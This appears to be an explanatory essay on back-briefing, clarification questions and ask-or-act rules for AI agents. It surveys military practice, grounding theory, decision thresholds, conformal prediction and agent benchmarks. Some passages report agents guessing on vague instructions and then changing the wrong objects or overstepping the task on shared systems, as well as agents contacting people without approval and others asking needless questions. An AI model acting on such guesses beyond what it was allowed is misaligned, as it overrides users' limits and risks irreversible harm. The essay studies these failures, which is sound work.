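# Back-briefing and clarification loops in AI planning systems: what they can and cannot guarantee

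## What back-briefing is and where it comes from

In a back-brief, a person who has received an instruction tells the person who gave it, before acting, what they understood and how they will carry it out. The term comes from military staff work. AI agents are systems, usually built on a language model, that act through tools such as a file system, a browser or an email account. Many can now do something similar by stating what they took a request to mean, asking about anything unclear, and waiting for the user's approval before they change anything. A clarification loop is the cycle of restating or asking, receiving an answer and revising, repeated until the user confirms.

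The loop lets a user catch a misunderstanding while it is still easy to correct. It offers much less assurance about what happens after the user confirms, because the system can interpret the request correctly and still carry it out incorrectly.

### The military practice

*Types of Rehearsals*, a US Army lessons-learned text from 1991, treats the back-brief as a kind of rehearsal and describes two uses for it. When the commander issues the operation order, subordinates repeat to him what he wants them to do and why. They should not leave until they can name the tasks the order specifies, the tasks it only implies, and their own mission in restated form. Reciting the order is not enough, because that would leave out the implied tasks. Later, once a subordinate has a plan, he tells the commander how he will accomplish the mission, ideally from a spot that overlooks the ground where it will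 happen.

Later doctrine gave the two uses separate names. *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations*, from a 1998 Army newsletter, follows the field manual of May 1997. A subordinate leader gives a confirmation brief immediately after receiving any instructions, covering the commander's intent, the unit's own task and purpose, and how its mission relates to those of other units. He gives a back-brief later, during planning, to explain how he intends to do the job. The Army also intended the back-brief to help the commander find problems in his own concept of operations, since a plan that sounds wrong may come from a subordinate who correctly understood a bad order.

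The services use these names differently. In Marine Corps University's *Brief Purpose*, the confirmation brief covers both the subordinate's understanding of the intent and how he plans to accomplish the mission. For AI agents, the broad sense of 1991 is more useful, because an agent can give its reading of the request and its plan in one message. The word "confirmation" can also mislead, because the subordinate gives a confirmation brief, whereas with an AI agent, confirmation is the user's statement that the restatement or plan is right and the system may proceed.

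The Army did not consider back-briefs sufficient on their own. According to the 1991 text, they expose problems in execution, but to a lesser degree than a rehearsal in which people physically act out the plan. The text also reports that 38 percent of task forces at the Army's combat training centers used back-briefs as their only rehearsal. It gives no count of the problems each method finds, so the ranking is professional judgement. The Army kept the ranking in *Backbriefs*, an appendix to a later field manual on fire support, which also repeats the advice not to assume that a subordinate has understood.

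### Readbacks and grounding

Aviation has a stricter relative of the back-brief, the readback. A pilot repeats a clearance to the air traffic controller, who listens for any discrepancy. (Controllers can miss an error in a readback, and a pilot can read back correctly and then do something else.)

Such repetition helps for a reason that applies to conversation in general. Clark and Brennan (1991) argued in *Grounding in Communication* that telling someone something has two parts. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. They continue until both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", a process Clark and Brennan call grounding. They also argued that people look for positive evidence of understanding, because someone who looked only for signs of trouble would often assume, with little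 justification, that they had been understood.

Some responses are stronger evidence of understanding than others. A listener may hear the words correctly without grasping what the speaker meant, and Clark and Brennan treat these as separate states. In one of their telephone transcripts, a caller gives his address as number forty-nine, the other party repeats "forty-one", and the caller corrects it. Verbatim repetition is good at catching that kind of slip, and callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back over 70 percent of the time. It is less useful for checking whether the listener understood the meaning. When a speaker in another transcript mentions a "young gentleman" from the park, his partner asks whether the man is Joe Wright. Giving a name instead of repeating the phrase shows whom the partner has in mind.

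A typed instruction normally reaches the agent intact, so an agent that repeats it word for word gives the user almost no evidence that it understood. A useful restatement has to put the request in different, more specific words that the user can recognise as right or wrong.

The two parties may also set different standards for what is "sufficient for current purposes." Clark and Brennan imagine a father who teaches a five-year-old to work a machine and keeps testing him long after the boy thinks he understands. An agent may likewise decide that a task is clear and stop checking well before the user would have wanted it to.

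### From subordinates to software agents

Brennan applied the account to machines in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*. In her example, a man emails a friend to propose meeting at a restaurant. He cannot treat the plan as shared just because he sent the message, and if he gets no reply he may phone. A person who types a command to an agent is in much the same position until the agent responds.

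The military analogy has limits. In *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019) describe human teams as only a metaphor for teams of people and software agents, because people and agents differ in their capacities, roles and ways of representing the world. They illustrate unstated intent with a robot told to "put a glass of water down". A person would look for a table rather than drop the glass or set it on the floor, and would ask only if no safe place was obvious.

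A current language model would probably handle the glass example correctly, because it requires only common knowledge. Facts specific to one user or firm are harder, because the model may have no way to know them. Developers also don't want an agent to stop at every gap. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it expects its models, when acting as agents, to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. The agent will therefore always have to guess some of what the user means.

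### An instruction with gaps in it

Suppose that in October 2026 a user tells an agent, "Archive last year's closed client accounts and leave the open ones alone." The instruction leaves at least three things unspecified, although it sounds complete.

- "Last year" may be the calendar year 2025 or the firm's last financial year. If the financial year runs from April to March, an account closed in February 2025 belongs only to the first and an account closed in February 2026 only to the second.
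- "Closed" may refer to a status field in the database, or to a client who has left and owes nothing. An account marked closed with an unpaid invoice fits one description and not the other.
- "Archive" may mean copying the records to another store, or moving them there, which deletes the originals.

With two readings of each, the instruction already has eight possible interpretations, where an interpretation is the meaning the system acts on. The instruction is therefore underspecified, meaning that even with the available context, it does not settle which actions the user wants.

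*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of agent tasks with information deliberately blurred or removed, sorts such gaps by whether they affect the goal, the context or the constraints. The goal is the final state and what must be delivered. The context is the entities, inputs and operational information needed to get there. The constraints are the permitted actions, approvals, and things the agent must preserve. Any of these can be ambiguous, with several reasonable readings, or missing. In the example, "archive" is an ambiguous goal, while "last year" and "closed" are ambiguous context. If the firm must keep the original records and the user did not mention it, a constraint is missing.

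The user stated one constraint, to leave the open accounts alone. Which accounts that protects depends on what "closed" means. An agent that goes by the status field will archive the account with the unpaid invoice and will have obeyed the constraint as it read it.

### Four exchanges that look alike

An agent can stop and put something to the user for several reasons, and the user's reply settles something different in each case.

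A restatement is the text, plan, table or picture in which an AI system shows its understanding of an instruction. Here it might read: "I will archive every account whose status changed to Closed between 1 January and 31 December 2025, and remove it from the live system." The user can dispute any part of it, including parts the agent never treated as uncertain.

With a clarifying question, an agent asks the user about something the instruction leaves open, such as which year is meant. The answer gives the agent information it lacked, but only on that point. If the agent asks about the year but silently assumes that archiving includes deletion, its more dangerous guess remains unchecked.

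When a user approves a plan, they approve a proposed course of action, such as finding the accounts, copying them, comparing the copies with the originals, and deleting the originals. The steps often show how the agent interpreted the request. For example, the user may first learn from the fourth step that the agent intends to delete anything. But a good step can still leave part of the interpretation unstated. "Find the closed accounts" doesn't specify how the agent will recognise a closed account.

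A permission prompt concerns a single action, such as deleting a folder. It generally comes from the harness, the software around a model that supplies its context, runs its tool calls and passes back the results. In its developer guide, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes two cases in which its agent software turns to the user: when no rule or setting has approved a tool call in advance, and when the model decides to ask a question. The first case depends on the kind of action and can arise even when the meaning of the request is clear. A user who approves deleting a folder has not confirmed that it contains the right accounts.

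Current products partly separate approving a plan from approving individual actions. xAI's *Plan Mode* (2026) states that its coding agent's move into planning is not a permission prompt, and the user still reviews the finished plan even under a setting that approves single actions automatically. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user who approves a plan can choose to review each edit separately afterwards. The same menu also lets the user, with a single choice, approve the plan and hand the review of later actions to an automated classifier.

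Users also respond differently to plans and permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans they see but only 3 percent of permission prompts. These are the vendor's own figures, published to support replacing most permission prompts with automated review, and many of the prompts are for harmless routine commands that users should approve. Even so, the gap is wide enough that a finding about one kind of approval should not be assumed to apply to the other.

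Research terms can hide the difference. Huang and colleagues count any explicit request to the user for information or permission as "clarification", so their clarification rate alone cannot show how often an agent asked what the user meant. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), a catalogue of agent actions, instead has separate entries for accepting an instruction, asking for clarification and reporting the outcome.

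### From intent to result

Several steps lie between what a user wants and what the user gets, and each can fail while the others succeed. Intent is the outcome the user wants and the limits they want respected, stated or not. The user puts part of this intent into an instruction. The agent forms an interpretation of the instruction, makes a plan, and takes actions (the execution). The result is the state of the world afterwards.

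| Link | In the archiving example | Can a yes given before the work check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Clear finished clients out of the live system and lose no records | Only the user knows it, and must compare everything else with it |
| Instruction | The sentence the user typed | The user can reread it, but its meaning is the thing in doubt |
| Interpretation | Status "Closed", calendar year 2025, archiving removes the original | Yes, as far as the restatement shows it |
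| Plan | Find, copy, compare, delete | Yes, if the agent shows the steps |
| Execution | The commands the agent actually runs | No, they have not run yet |
| Result | What the live system and the archive hold afterwards | No, the user can see at most a forecast |

The user therefore confirms the interpretation, which is the middle of the chain, and does so indirectly, by comparing a description of it with an intent that may itself be unfinished. Someone who has never thought about unpaid invoices learns from the restatement that there is a decision to make, much as a commander may find the flaw in his own concept when a subordinate explains it back to him.

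Other checks come later. With a permission prompt, the user approves or rejects one action just before it runs. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) uses "confirmation" to mean that the user reviews steps the agent has already carried out and corrects any that went wrong. The paper is about execution, and a user could approve every step as competently done even if the agent had misread "last year".

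An agent can also predict the results of its actions before it takes them. Barnes and colleagues distinguish three things an agent can show its operator: its plan, the reasoning behind the plan, and the outcomes it predicts, with their likelihood. For the archiving task, the agent might predict that 212 accounts will leave the live system and that none of the open ones will change. The user can question that number before approving the plan, and compare the prediction with the live system once the agent has finished.

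## How a system decides whether to ask

An agent can't ask about every gap in an instruction, so it needs a way to choose which ones are worth the user's time. The basic rule is to ask when the loss the agent expects to avoid by asking outweighs the disruption to the user. Agents often estimate these quantities poorly.

### The ask-or-act rule

The rule goes back to Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which sets out when software should act on a guess about what its user wants. His test system, LookOut, read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

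Horvitz gave each option two values, one for when the user wants the service and one for when the user doesn't. Weighting these values by their probabilities gives the option's expected value. Asking is usually a little worse than acting if the user wants the service, and much better if the user doesn't. The best choice therefore changes at two probability thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and acted above the higher one.

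An agent that has received an explicit instruction can rarely justify doing nothing, so the threshold between asking and acting matters most. It depends on three quantities:

- p is the probability that the agent's preferred interpretation is wrong.
- L is the loss if the agent acts on a wrong interpretation, including the work of undoing it.
- c is the cost of the question, which includes the user's time, the delay and the broken concentration.

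If an agent acts without asking, it has a probability p of incurring a loss L, so its expected loss is p × L. Asking incurs a loss c. If the user's answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when p × L is greater than c, or equivalently when p is greater than c / L.

Suppose a user tells an agent to archive last year's closed accounts. The agent reads "last year" as the calendar year 2025, but there is a 20 percent chance that the user meant the financial year. Answering a question would take the user two minutes. The figures in this example are invented.

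| | Archiving only copies the records | Archiving deletes the originals, with no backup |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the reading is wrong (p) | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| Loss if it is wrong (L) | 5 minutes to remove the wrong copies and run the job again | 600 minutes to rebuild records from other sources |
| Expected loss avoided by asking (p × L) | 1 minute | 120 minutes |
| Cost of the question (c) | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
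| Better choice | Proceed | Ask |
| Doubt above which asking pays (c / L) | 40 percent | 0.33 percent |

The agent is equally unsure in both columns. With copies, it can proceed on a reading that is only 60 percent likely to be right. With deletion, it would need to be more than 99.6 percent sure.

The agent may also have less disruptive options than asking. It can check the database first. If no account closed in the months where the two years differ, the answer would change nothing, so the agent doesn't need to ask. It can also copy the accounts now and ask only before deleting the originals, which reduces the harm a wrong guess could do, though the agent remains uncertain. Horvitz similarly advised designers to prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user.

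How much a question disrupts the user also depends on when it is asked. Horvitz measured how long users spent on messages of different lengths before they were ready for calendar help, and LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. Users could set the values or the thresholds themselves. If a user did not reply to a question, LookOut withdrew it and did not act.

The calculation above assumes that the answer removes all doubt. If a probability of error r remains afterwards, asking saves only (p − r) × L. The agent also has to estimate p itself, which is a bigger difficulty. If it never considers that an account marked closed may have an unpaid invoice, its estimate of p for the word "closed" is zero, and it will not ask, however large L is.

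### Estimating the doubt

LookOut took its probability from a text classifier trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar. A general-purpose agent can receive instructions about almost anything, so its developer has no comparable set of examples. The easiest substitute is to prompt the language model for a confidence estimate.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, argues that a single confidence score doesn't distinguish between two reasons for being unsure. A shopping agent may be unsure because the shop has many similar shirts, or because the user never mentioned a colour, and it should ask the user only in the second case.

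His method has the model write two numbers at every step. Request uncertainty is 0 if the goal has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 if it leaves open at least one choice the user probably has a preference about, and 1 if critical details are missing. Action confidence is the model's estimate of how likely its next action is to advance the task, given its current reading of the goal. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask. The model writes this number before choosing an action so that it considers any gap in the request first.

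Matsnev tested the method with five language models on simulated shopping and household tasks. He removed details from half of the tasks, leaving goals such as "put a mug somewhere". He measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the agent asks about most of the incomplete tasks and few of the complete ones. Using two confidence scores instead of one raised the average F1 across the five models from 0.39 to 0.68 on the household tasks and from 0.18 to 0.46 on the shopping tasks. Some results were still poor. With the new method, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 asked about 48 percent of the incomplete household tasks but only about 10 percent of the incomplete shopping tasks.

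It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from separating the two kinds of doubt, because the two-score prompt also told the model at some length to look for open choices, while the single-score prompts had only a sentence or two about missing details. The tests measured only whether the agent asked, since any request for clarification on an incomplete task, however vague, returned the full original goal.

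The ask-or-act rule can't simply use these numbers as probabilities. GPT-5.1's stated confidence in its actions was higher than its actual success rate on every benchmark, and Matsnev concludes that such scores can rank cases but need recalibration before they can serve as probabilities. Request uncertainty has a similar problem. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of incomplete household tasks on which GPT-5.1 asked fell from 48 percent to under 4 percent. A fixed threshold also ignores the stakes, so an agent using one would have to be just as unsure before asking about a deletion as before asking about a copy.

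This kind of score would miss some gaps. What Huang and colleagues call a missing constraint, such as an unmentioned duty to keep original records, leaves nothing odd in the wording for the model to detect.

Making the model report its doubts may also take attention away from the task. The average success rate across all models and benchmarks fell slightly, from 28.6 percent with the simplest single-score prompt to 27.0 percent with the two-score prompt. GPT-5.1's success rate on a set of simulated websites fell much more, from 32.1 to 19.2 percent. In the failed runs that Matsnev inspected, the model often spent much of its reasoning on whether the goal was complete and little on what to do next.

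### KnowNo and conformal prediction

An older method corrects for a model's unreliable confidence using cases where the right answer is known. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built this method, which they called KnowNo, for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. In their main example, someone tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

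KnowNo works as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and proposes four possible next actions. The software adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here".
2. The software presents the five choices as a multiple-choice question and reads off the probability that the model assigns to each letter. Using single letters avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on their length.
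3. Before the robot goes into use, the researchers collect a calibration set of 400 scenarios and label the correct choice in each. For every scenario they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct choice.
4. They sort the error scores and pick a cut-off, q. For a target success rate of 85 percent, q is the 341st smallest of the 400 scores, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341. (They also make a small adjustment, described below.)
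5. In a new scenario, the software keeps every choice to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.
6. If exactly one choice survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose q is 0.7, so a choice remains only if its probability is at least 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain and the robot asks. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead.

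This technique, called conformal prediction, does not require the model's confidence to be accurate. If a model often gives the correct choice a low probability, it produces high error scores in calibration. These lower the probability an option needs to remain under consideration, so the robot asks more often. In one set of kitchen tasks, Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model, Google's PaLM 2, with GPT-3.5, which had a marked bias towards certain option letters. The robot still met the 85 percent target for choosing a correct plan, but it needed help in 86 percent of cases instead of 67 percent.

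The method guarantees that, if the developer sets an acceptable failure rate ε, the surviving choices include the correct one with probability at least 1 − ε. If the person then always answers correctly, the robot can fail only when the correct choice did not survive, so it completes at least 1 − ε of its tasks. A calibration set may be unrepresentative by chance, so the adjustment in step 4 makes the result hold with 99 percent probability over the choice of set. For tasks with several steps, the researchers calibrate on the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct action anywhere in the sequence, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

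It holds only under several assumptions:

- The new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios, and the calibration scenarios are independent of one another.
- The person picks the correct choice whenever it survives, supplies the right action if the surviving choice is "not listed", and stops the robot if no surviving choice is right.
- The text given to the model correctly describes the objects in the scene.
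- The robot can carry out the action it has selected.

The basic version also assumes a single correct choice at each step, though Ren and colleagues extend it to cases with several.

The last assumption failed noticeably in a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot arrived at a correct plan in 87 percent of trials, above the target of 85 percent, but it completed the task in only 76 percent because it sometimes failed to carry out the planned actions. A person's answers could not correct those failures. Asking still helped a great deal. Without help, the robot planned correctly in 62 percent of trials and completed the task in 51 percent.

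Meeting the target can also require a lot of help. In a food-sorting test with a target of 75 percent, the robot asked at 58 percent of steps and needed help at least once in 92 percent of trials.

KnowNo limits how often the robot fails, but not how badly. Putting the metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting a block on the wrong side of a dish. The failure rate is also an average over all scenarios, so a robot could meet its 85 percent target while getting most of the dangerous instructions wrong. Horvitz's rule handles this better because it includes the loss, but it gives no guarantee about the probability.

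The method would be hard to apply to the archiving agent. A developer would need a few hundred comparable requests, each labeled with what the user actually intended, and would need to collect new ones whenever users or tasks changed. The software also needs the model's output probabilities, and Matsnev notes that most commercial model services do not expose them. His own method works without them but has no guarantee.

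### Choosing and learning what to ask

An agent that has decided to ask still has to find a useful question. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) judges a question by how much its answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. If all eight interpretations of the archiving instruction are equally likely, the uncertainty is three bits, because three yes-or-no answers would identify the right one. Asking "Calendar year or financial year?" halves the possibilities and gains one bit. Asking "Could you give me more detail?" gains nothing if the user just repeats the instruction.

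Measured by information gain, questions about "last year", "closed" and "archive" are equally good, although only the one about "archive" settles whether the originals survive. Information gain is therefore a sound way to choose between questions when the possible mistakes would do about the same harm. Otherwise, the agent also has to consider how harmful each mistake would be.

In open conversation, nobody can calculate the average over every possible goal and reply. Deng and colleagues therefore train a small language model, the clarifier, on tasks that come with the user's true goal. They reward the clarifier according to how much a question and its answer raise the probability that the model gives to that goal. If it asks nothing, the reward is zero. The simulated user reveals details only in reply to specific, relevant questions, because otherwise the clarifier could earn rewards by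 asking vague ones.

Researchers tested a clarifier on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. With vague instructions and no clarifier, the agent completed an average of 15.4 percent of the tasks. The trained clarifier raised this to 17.8 percent, asking 1.3 questions per task. Before training, the same model asked 4.2 questions per task, and the agent completed 14.9 percent, slightly less than with no clarifier. The gain from training is modest, and the airline half of the test had only 50 tasks, but the comparison shows that asking more questions does not in itself improve results.

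Timing also limits the method, because the clarifier runs only after the agent has called a tool and seen the result. This works well when a search has failed for lack of an order number, but it is too late if the call has already deleted something.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, September 2026) presents CIGAsk, a training method that teaches a model when to ask as well as what to ask. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training strengthens those that earn more reward. CIGAsk adds two rewards to the basic one for a correct final answer.

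One training method rewards a model for asking useful questions. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the model in training gets a higher reward if the reply made the correct answer more likely. When Li and colleagues let the model in training do the scoring instead, it asked for clarification on only 23 percent of ambiguous queries.

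The other reward depends on whether the model asks for clarification. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear query. It gets nothing extra for answering a clear query directly.

One test query shows why the wording of a clarifying question matters. A user asked about a financial table covering 2018 and 2019, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" A prompted model asked for more context, and when the user repeated the request, it gave a wrong figure. The model trained with CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure.

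The results in the table below all use the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, on a set of questions about financial reports. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the words of the final answer match the correct one.

| Method | Asks when the query is ambiguous | Asks when the query is clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that makes the model ask first every time | 100 percent | 100 percent | 0.18 |
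| Prompt that lets the model choose | 33 percent | 41 percent | 0.48 |
| CIGAsk | 87 percent | 26 percent | 0.80 |
| CIGAsk without the reward for useful questions | 76 percent | 17 percent | 0.74 |
| CIGAsk without the reward for when to ask | 17 percent | 4 percent | 0.74 |

Li and colleagues conclude that prompting alone is not enough. Their results clearly support this for Qwen2.5, a small model from 2024, which asked about clear queries more often than about ambiguous ones when it could choose whether to ask. But the conclusion should not be generalized to all models. In Matsnev's household tasks, prompting alone made GPT-5.1 quite selective, and about 94 percent of the tasks on which it asked were incomplete.

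Even the trained model asks many needless questions. Only about 16 percent of the queries in this collection are ambiguous. At the rates in the table, 100 queries would lead to about 14 useful questions and 22 needless ones, so roughly 60 percent of the questions would be needless. A user might still accept that if a wrong answer would have serious consequences. The rewards also fix how heavily training penalizes a missed question relative to a needless one, whereas under the ask-or-act rule that ratio should depend on the task.

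The experiments cover only question answering, so a wrong guess never changed a file or sent a message. Li and colleagues ran each configuration once. They used GPT-4o to simulate the user and gave it the intended meaning, but real users may give vaguer answers or none.

### What OpenAI tells its models

Developers also influence the decision through written rules. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. The October 27, 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) tells the model to "reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This instruction addresses the risk that the model pursues the wrong goal, for example by deleting every file when asked to clean up the desktop. OpenAI lists execution errors, in which the model understands the task but makes a mistake, as a separate risk. Its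 remedies for those errors include limiting side effects and expressing uncertainty.

The wording is close to the ask-or-act rule, since an action is sensitive to an assumption when a different reading would call for a different action. It doesn't specify how much doubt justifies a question, or how that threshold should change with the stakes. The model has to weigh the rule against OpenAI's expectation that agents fill in missing details themselves.

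The February 2025 edition gave the advice a fairly low rank. Thezvi's outline of that edition in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the guidelines, which are defaults that context can override. The heading also covers stating assumptions. An agent that states its assumption and carries on does not make the user reply, but the statement prevents a mistake only if the user reads it before the action runs.

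### Guessing and needless asking

Tests of coding agents suggest that they guess far too often. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a benchmark built from 69 kinds of task in running software systems, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release. Each task has 32 wordings, which differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the object, and whether they place the task on a contained system or on a shared one where a mistake would spread. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same, so any change in behaviour comes from the wording.

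The researchers ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode in five combinations of agent and model, with confirmation of individual actions switched off. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task required. Depending on the combination, the agent made at least one of these errors in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which it acted. The paper's abstract gives the same range for all runs. Most of the wrong-object errors came from vague references such as "the old one".

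The range does not estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary work, because only one of the 32 wordings is fully explicit. But the benchmark does not detect all guessing, because the intended object stays the same however vague the wording becomes, and an agent that picks it by luck gets credit for a safe success.

More worryingly, agents were almost as likely to act when the wording pointed to a shared or production system as when it pointed to a contained one. An agent should ask at a lower level of doubt when the possible loss is greater. These agents barely adjusted, so they were not using a comparison like Horvitz's to decide whether to act.

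Needless asking is harder to measure, because a test has to include cases where the user has already given permission. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) includes cases with and without permission. The researchers work for Wajo AI and compare the company's own assistant, Fo, with other systems on tasks the company designed, so the results need some caution. In a typical trap, the user says "see what Dana thinks" about a draft they have not approved for sending, and the assistant should ask before sending it. In the matched control, the user wants the message sent, and the assistant should send it.

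| | Trap runs with a violation | User replies per trap task run | User replies per control run | Controls passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, basic instructions | 48 of 169 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 403 of 430 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, basic instructions | 43 of 174 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 403 of 427 |
| Fo | 10 of 172 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 394 of 432 |

Fo committed far fewer violations, such as contacting people without approval and revealing private details. But it took up more of the user's time. On the controls, where the answer was always yes, the simulated user had to reply to Fo about two and a half times as often as to Claude Opus 5.5, and Fo failed slightly more of them.

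Whether the extra questions are worthwhile depends partly on how common the traps are in real use, which the study does not measure. Suppose one task in ten resembles a trap and the rest resemble controls. Over ten tasks, Fo would need about 2.7 more replies than Claude Opus 5.5 and would commit about 0.19 fewer violations, or between 14 and 15 extra replies for each violation avoided. At two minutes a reply, that is about half an hour of the user's time. This would be worthwhile if a violation means sending a private diagnosis to a group of friends, but not if it means sending a harmless email a little early. The estimate is rough because Fo's harness changes more than how often it asks.

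Much of Fo's caution came from the harness rather than the model's own judgement. According to Olieslagers and colleagues, Fo composed much the same unrequested emails whether or not its guardrails, the automatic checks on its actions, were on. When they were on, the harness held the email back and Fo asked the user. Where no guardrail applied, such as when accepting a meeting on the user's behalf, Fo committed the user as readily as it did with the guardrails off.

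## How the system states its understanding

A restatement can expose a misreading only if the misreading appears in it. That depends on the restatement's form and on what the software generates it from.

### Six restatements of one instruction

In the earlier example, the user tells the agent to "Archive last year's closed client accounts and leave the open ones alone." Suppose the agent reads "last year" as the firm's last financial year, April 2025 to March 2026, but the user meant the calendar year 2025. The agent also intends to delete the originals. It could show the user any of these six restatements.

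| Form | What the software makes it from | What the user sees | Shows the financial year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim repetition | The instruction | "You want me to archive last year's closed client accounts and leave the open ones alone." | No |
| Paraphrase | The instruction | "I'll put the clients whose accounts closed last year into the archive. Open accounts will stay in the live system." | No |
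| Filled-in fields | Values taken from the instruction, plus defaults | Action: archive. Status: Closed. Period: 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026. Leave alone: status Open. | Yes |
| Step-by-step plan | The agent's plan | "1. Find the accounts closed last year. 2. Copy them to the archive. 3. Compare the copies with the originals. 4. Delete the originals." | No |
| Translation of the code | The query that will run | "Select accounts where status is Closed and the closing date is from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026. Copy them to the archive. Delete them from the live system." | Yes |
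| Preview of effects | A read-only run of the same query | "212 accounts will leave the live system. The earliest closed on 3 April 2025, the latest on 27 March 2026." | Yes |

Holder's 2017 review for the US Army Research Laboratory, *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, follows Clark in calling verbatim repetition a "display" of understanding and paraphrase a "demonstration" of it. The paraphrase in the table demonstrates very little, because it rewords everything except the phrase in doubt. A paraphrase or a plan could give the dates, but neither form requires the model to include them.

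A form field that accepts only dates obliges the system to give a date. Researchers have used such forms for military orders. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (2022) represents a commander's intent as a set of goals and constraints, and describes a model trained to infer them from everyday language. In *Team Players*, Strachan (2026) describes a $100 million US defence prize for software that turns plain-language orders into tasks for uncrewed vehicles, and warns that language models tend to fill in gaps and make assumptions.

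On a form, a value the model filled in looks the same as one the user supplied. One remedy is to mark the values the model assumed. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of military planning by language models, has the model separate its planning assumptions from facts and word each assumption so that someone can later confirm or deny it. The archiving agent could write "Period: financial year 2025–26 (assumed)". A form still covers only what its designer anticipated, and the archiving agent's form has no field for unpaid invoices.

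The plan makes the deletion plain but leaves the year open, so it exposes a wrong operation better than a wrong choice of accounts.

A preview can reveal misreadings that the user would miss in a written description. If the list of 212 accounts includes a client who still owes money, the user may realise that "closed" was the wrong test. But few users will read 212 rows, and the total alone helps only someone who knows roughly what it should be, so the agent has to choose which rows to show. Showing the accounts with the earliest and latest closing dates lets the user catch a wrong year, and showing those with money owing lets them catch a wrong meaning of "closed".

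Some evidence indicates that predictions help people judge an agent's proposals. Barnes and colleagues cite experiments in three military settings in which operators were better at deciding which proposals to use when they saw more of the agent's plan, reasoning and predicted outcomes. Each decision in those experiments stood alone, so the results do not show how well a preview works when the situation keeps changing.

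### What the restatement is made from

The simplest way to produce a restatement is to have the model write it straight from the instruction. Once the user agrees, the model writes the commands. The restatement and the commands are then separate pieces of generated text, and nothing in the software forces them to match.

Suppose the agent writes, "I will archive accounts that closed between 1 January and 31 December 2025." That is what the user meant, so the user confirms. The agent then finds a database column called financial_year and writes a query that selects 2025 in it. The user checked the restatement properly, but the agent still archives the wrong accounts.

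If the agent writes the query first and the software generates the restatement from that query, a wrong column will appear in the restatement before anything runs. This checks the interpretation the system will act on, whereas a restatement generated from the instruction only checks whether the model can describe the request correctly.

Let p be the probability that the commands follow a wrong interpretation, and s the share of those cases in which the restatement shows the error. Even if the user notices every error shown and the agent then fixes it, a task still goes wrong with probability p × (1 − s). If p is 20 percent and s is 70 percent (both invented), 6 percent of tasks go wrong. If a mistake wastes 600 minutes, as in the earlier deletion example, the expected loss is 36 minutes per task. A more attentive user could not reduce this loss, but a restatement that follows the commands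 more closely would, by raising s.

Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, built a spreadsheet tool that works from the code. It handles a request as follows:

1. The user types a request. The software sends it, with a description of the spreadsheet, to Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python code.
2. The software runs the code and shows the result. The user never sees the code itself.
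3. A conventional program, not a language model, analyses the code, works out what each operation does to the table, and uses templates to turn the operations into short steps in English.
4. The user can edit the steps and submit them as a new request, for which Codex writes new code.

In one test task, a participant asked for "The number of superbowls the city of New Orleans has won", and Codex wrote code that counted games played in New Orleans. The translated steps began with "select rows where column Host City is New Orleans", which the participant changed to select rows where the winner was the New Orleans Saints. A paraphrase of the original request would have been correct but would not have revealed the mistake.

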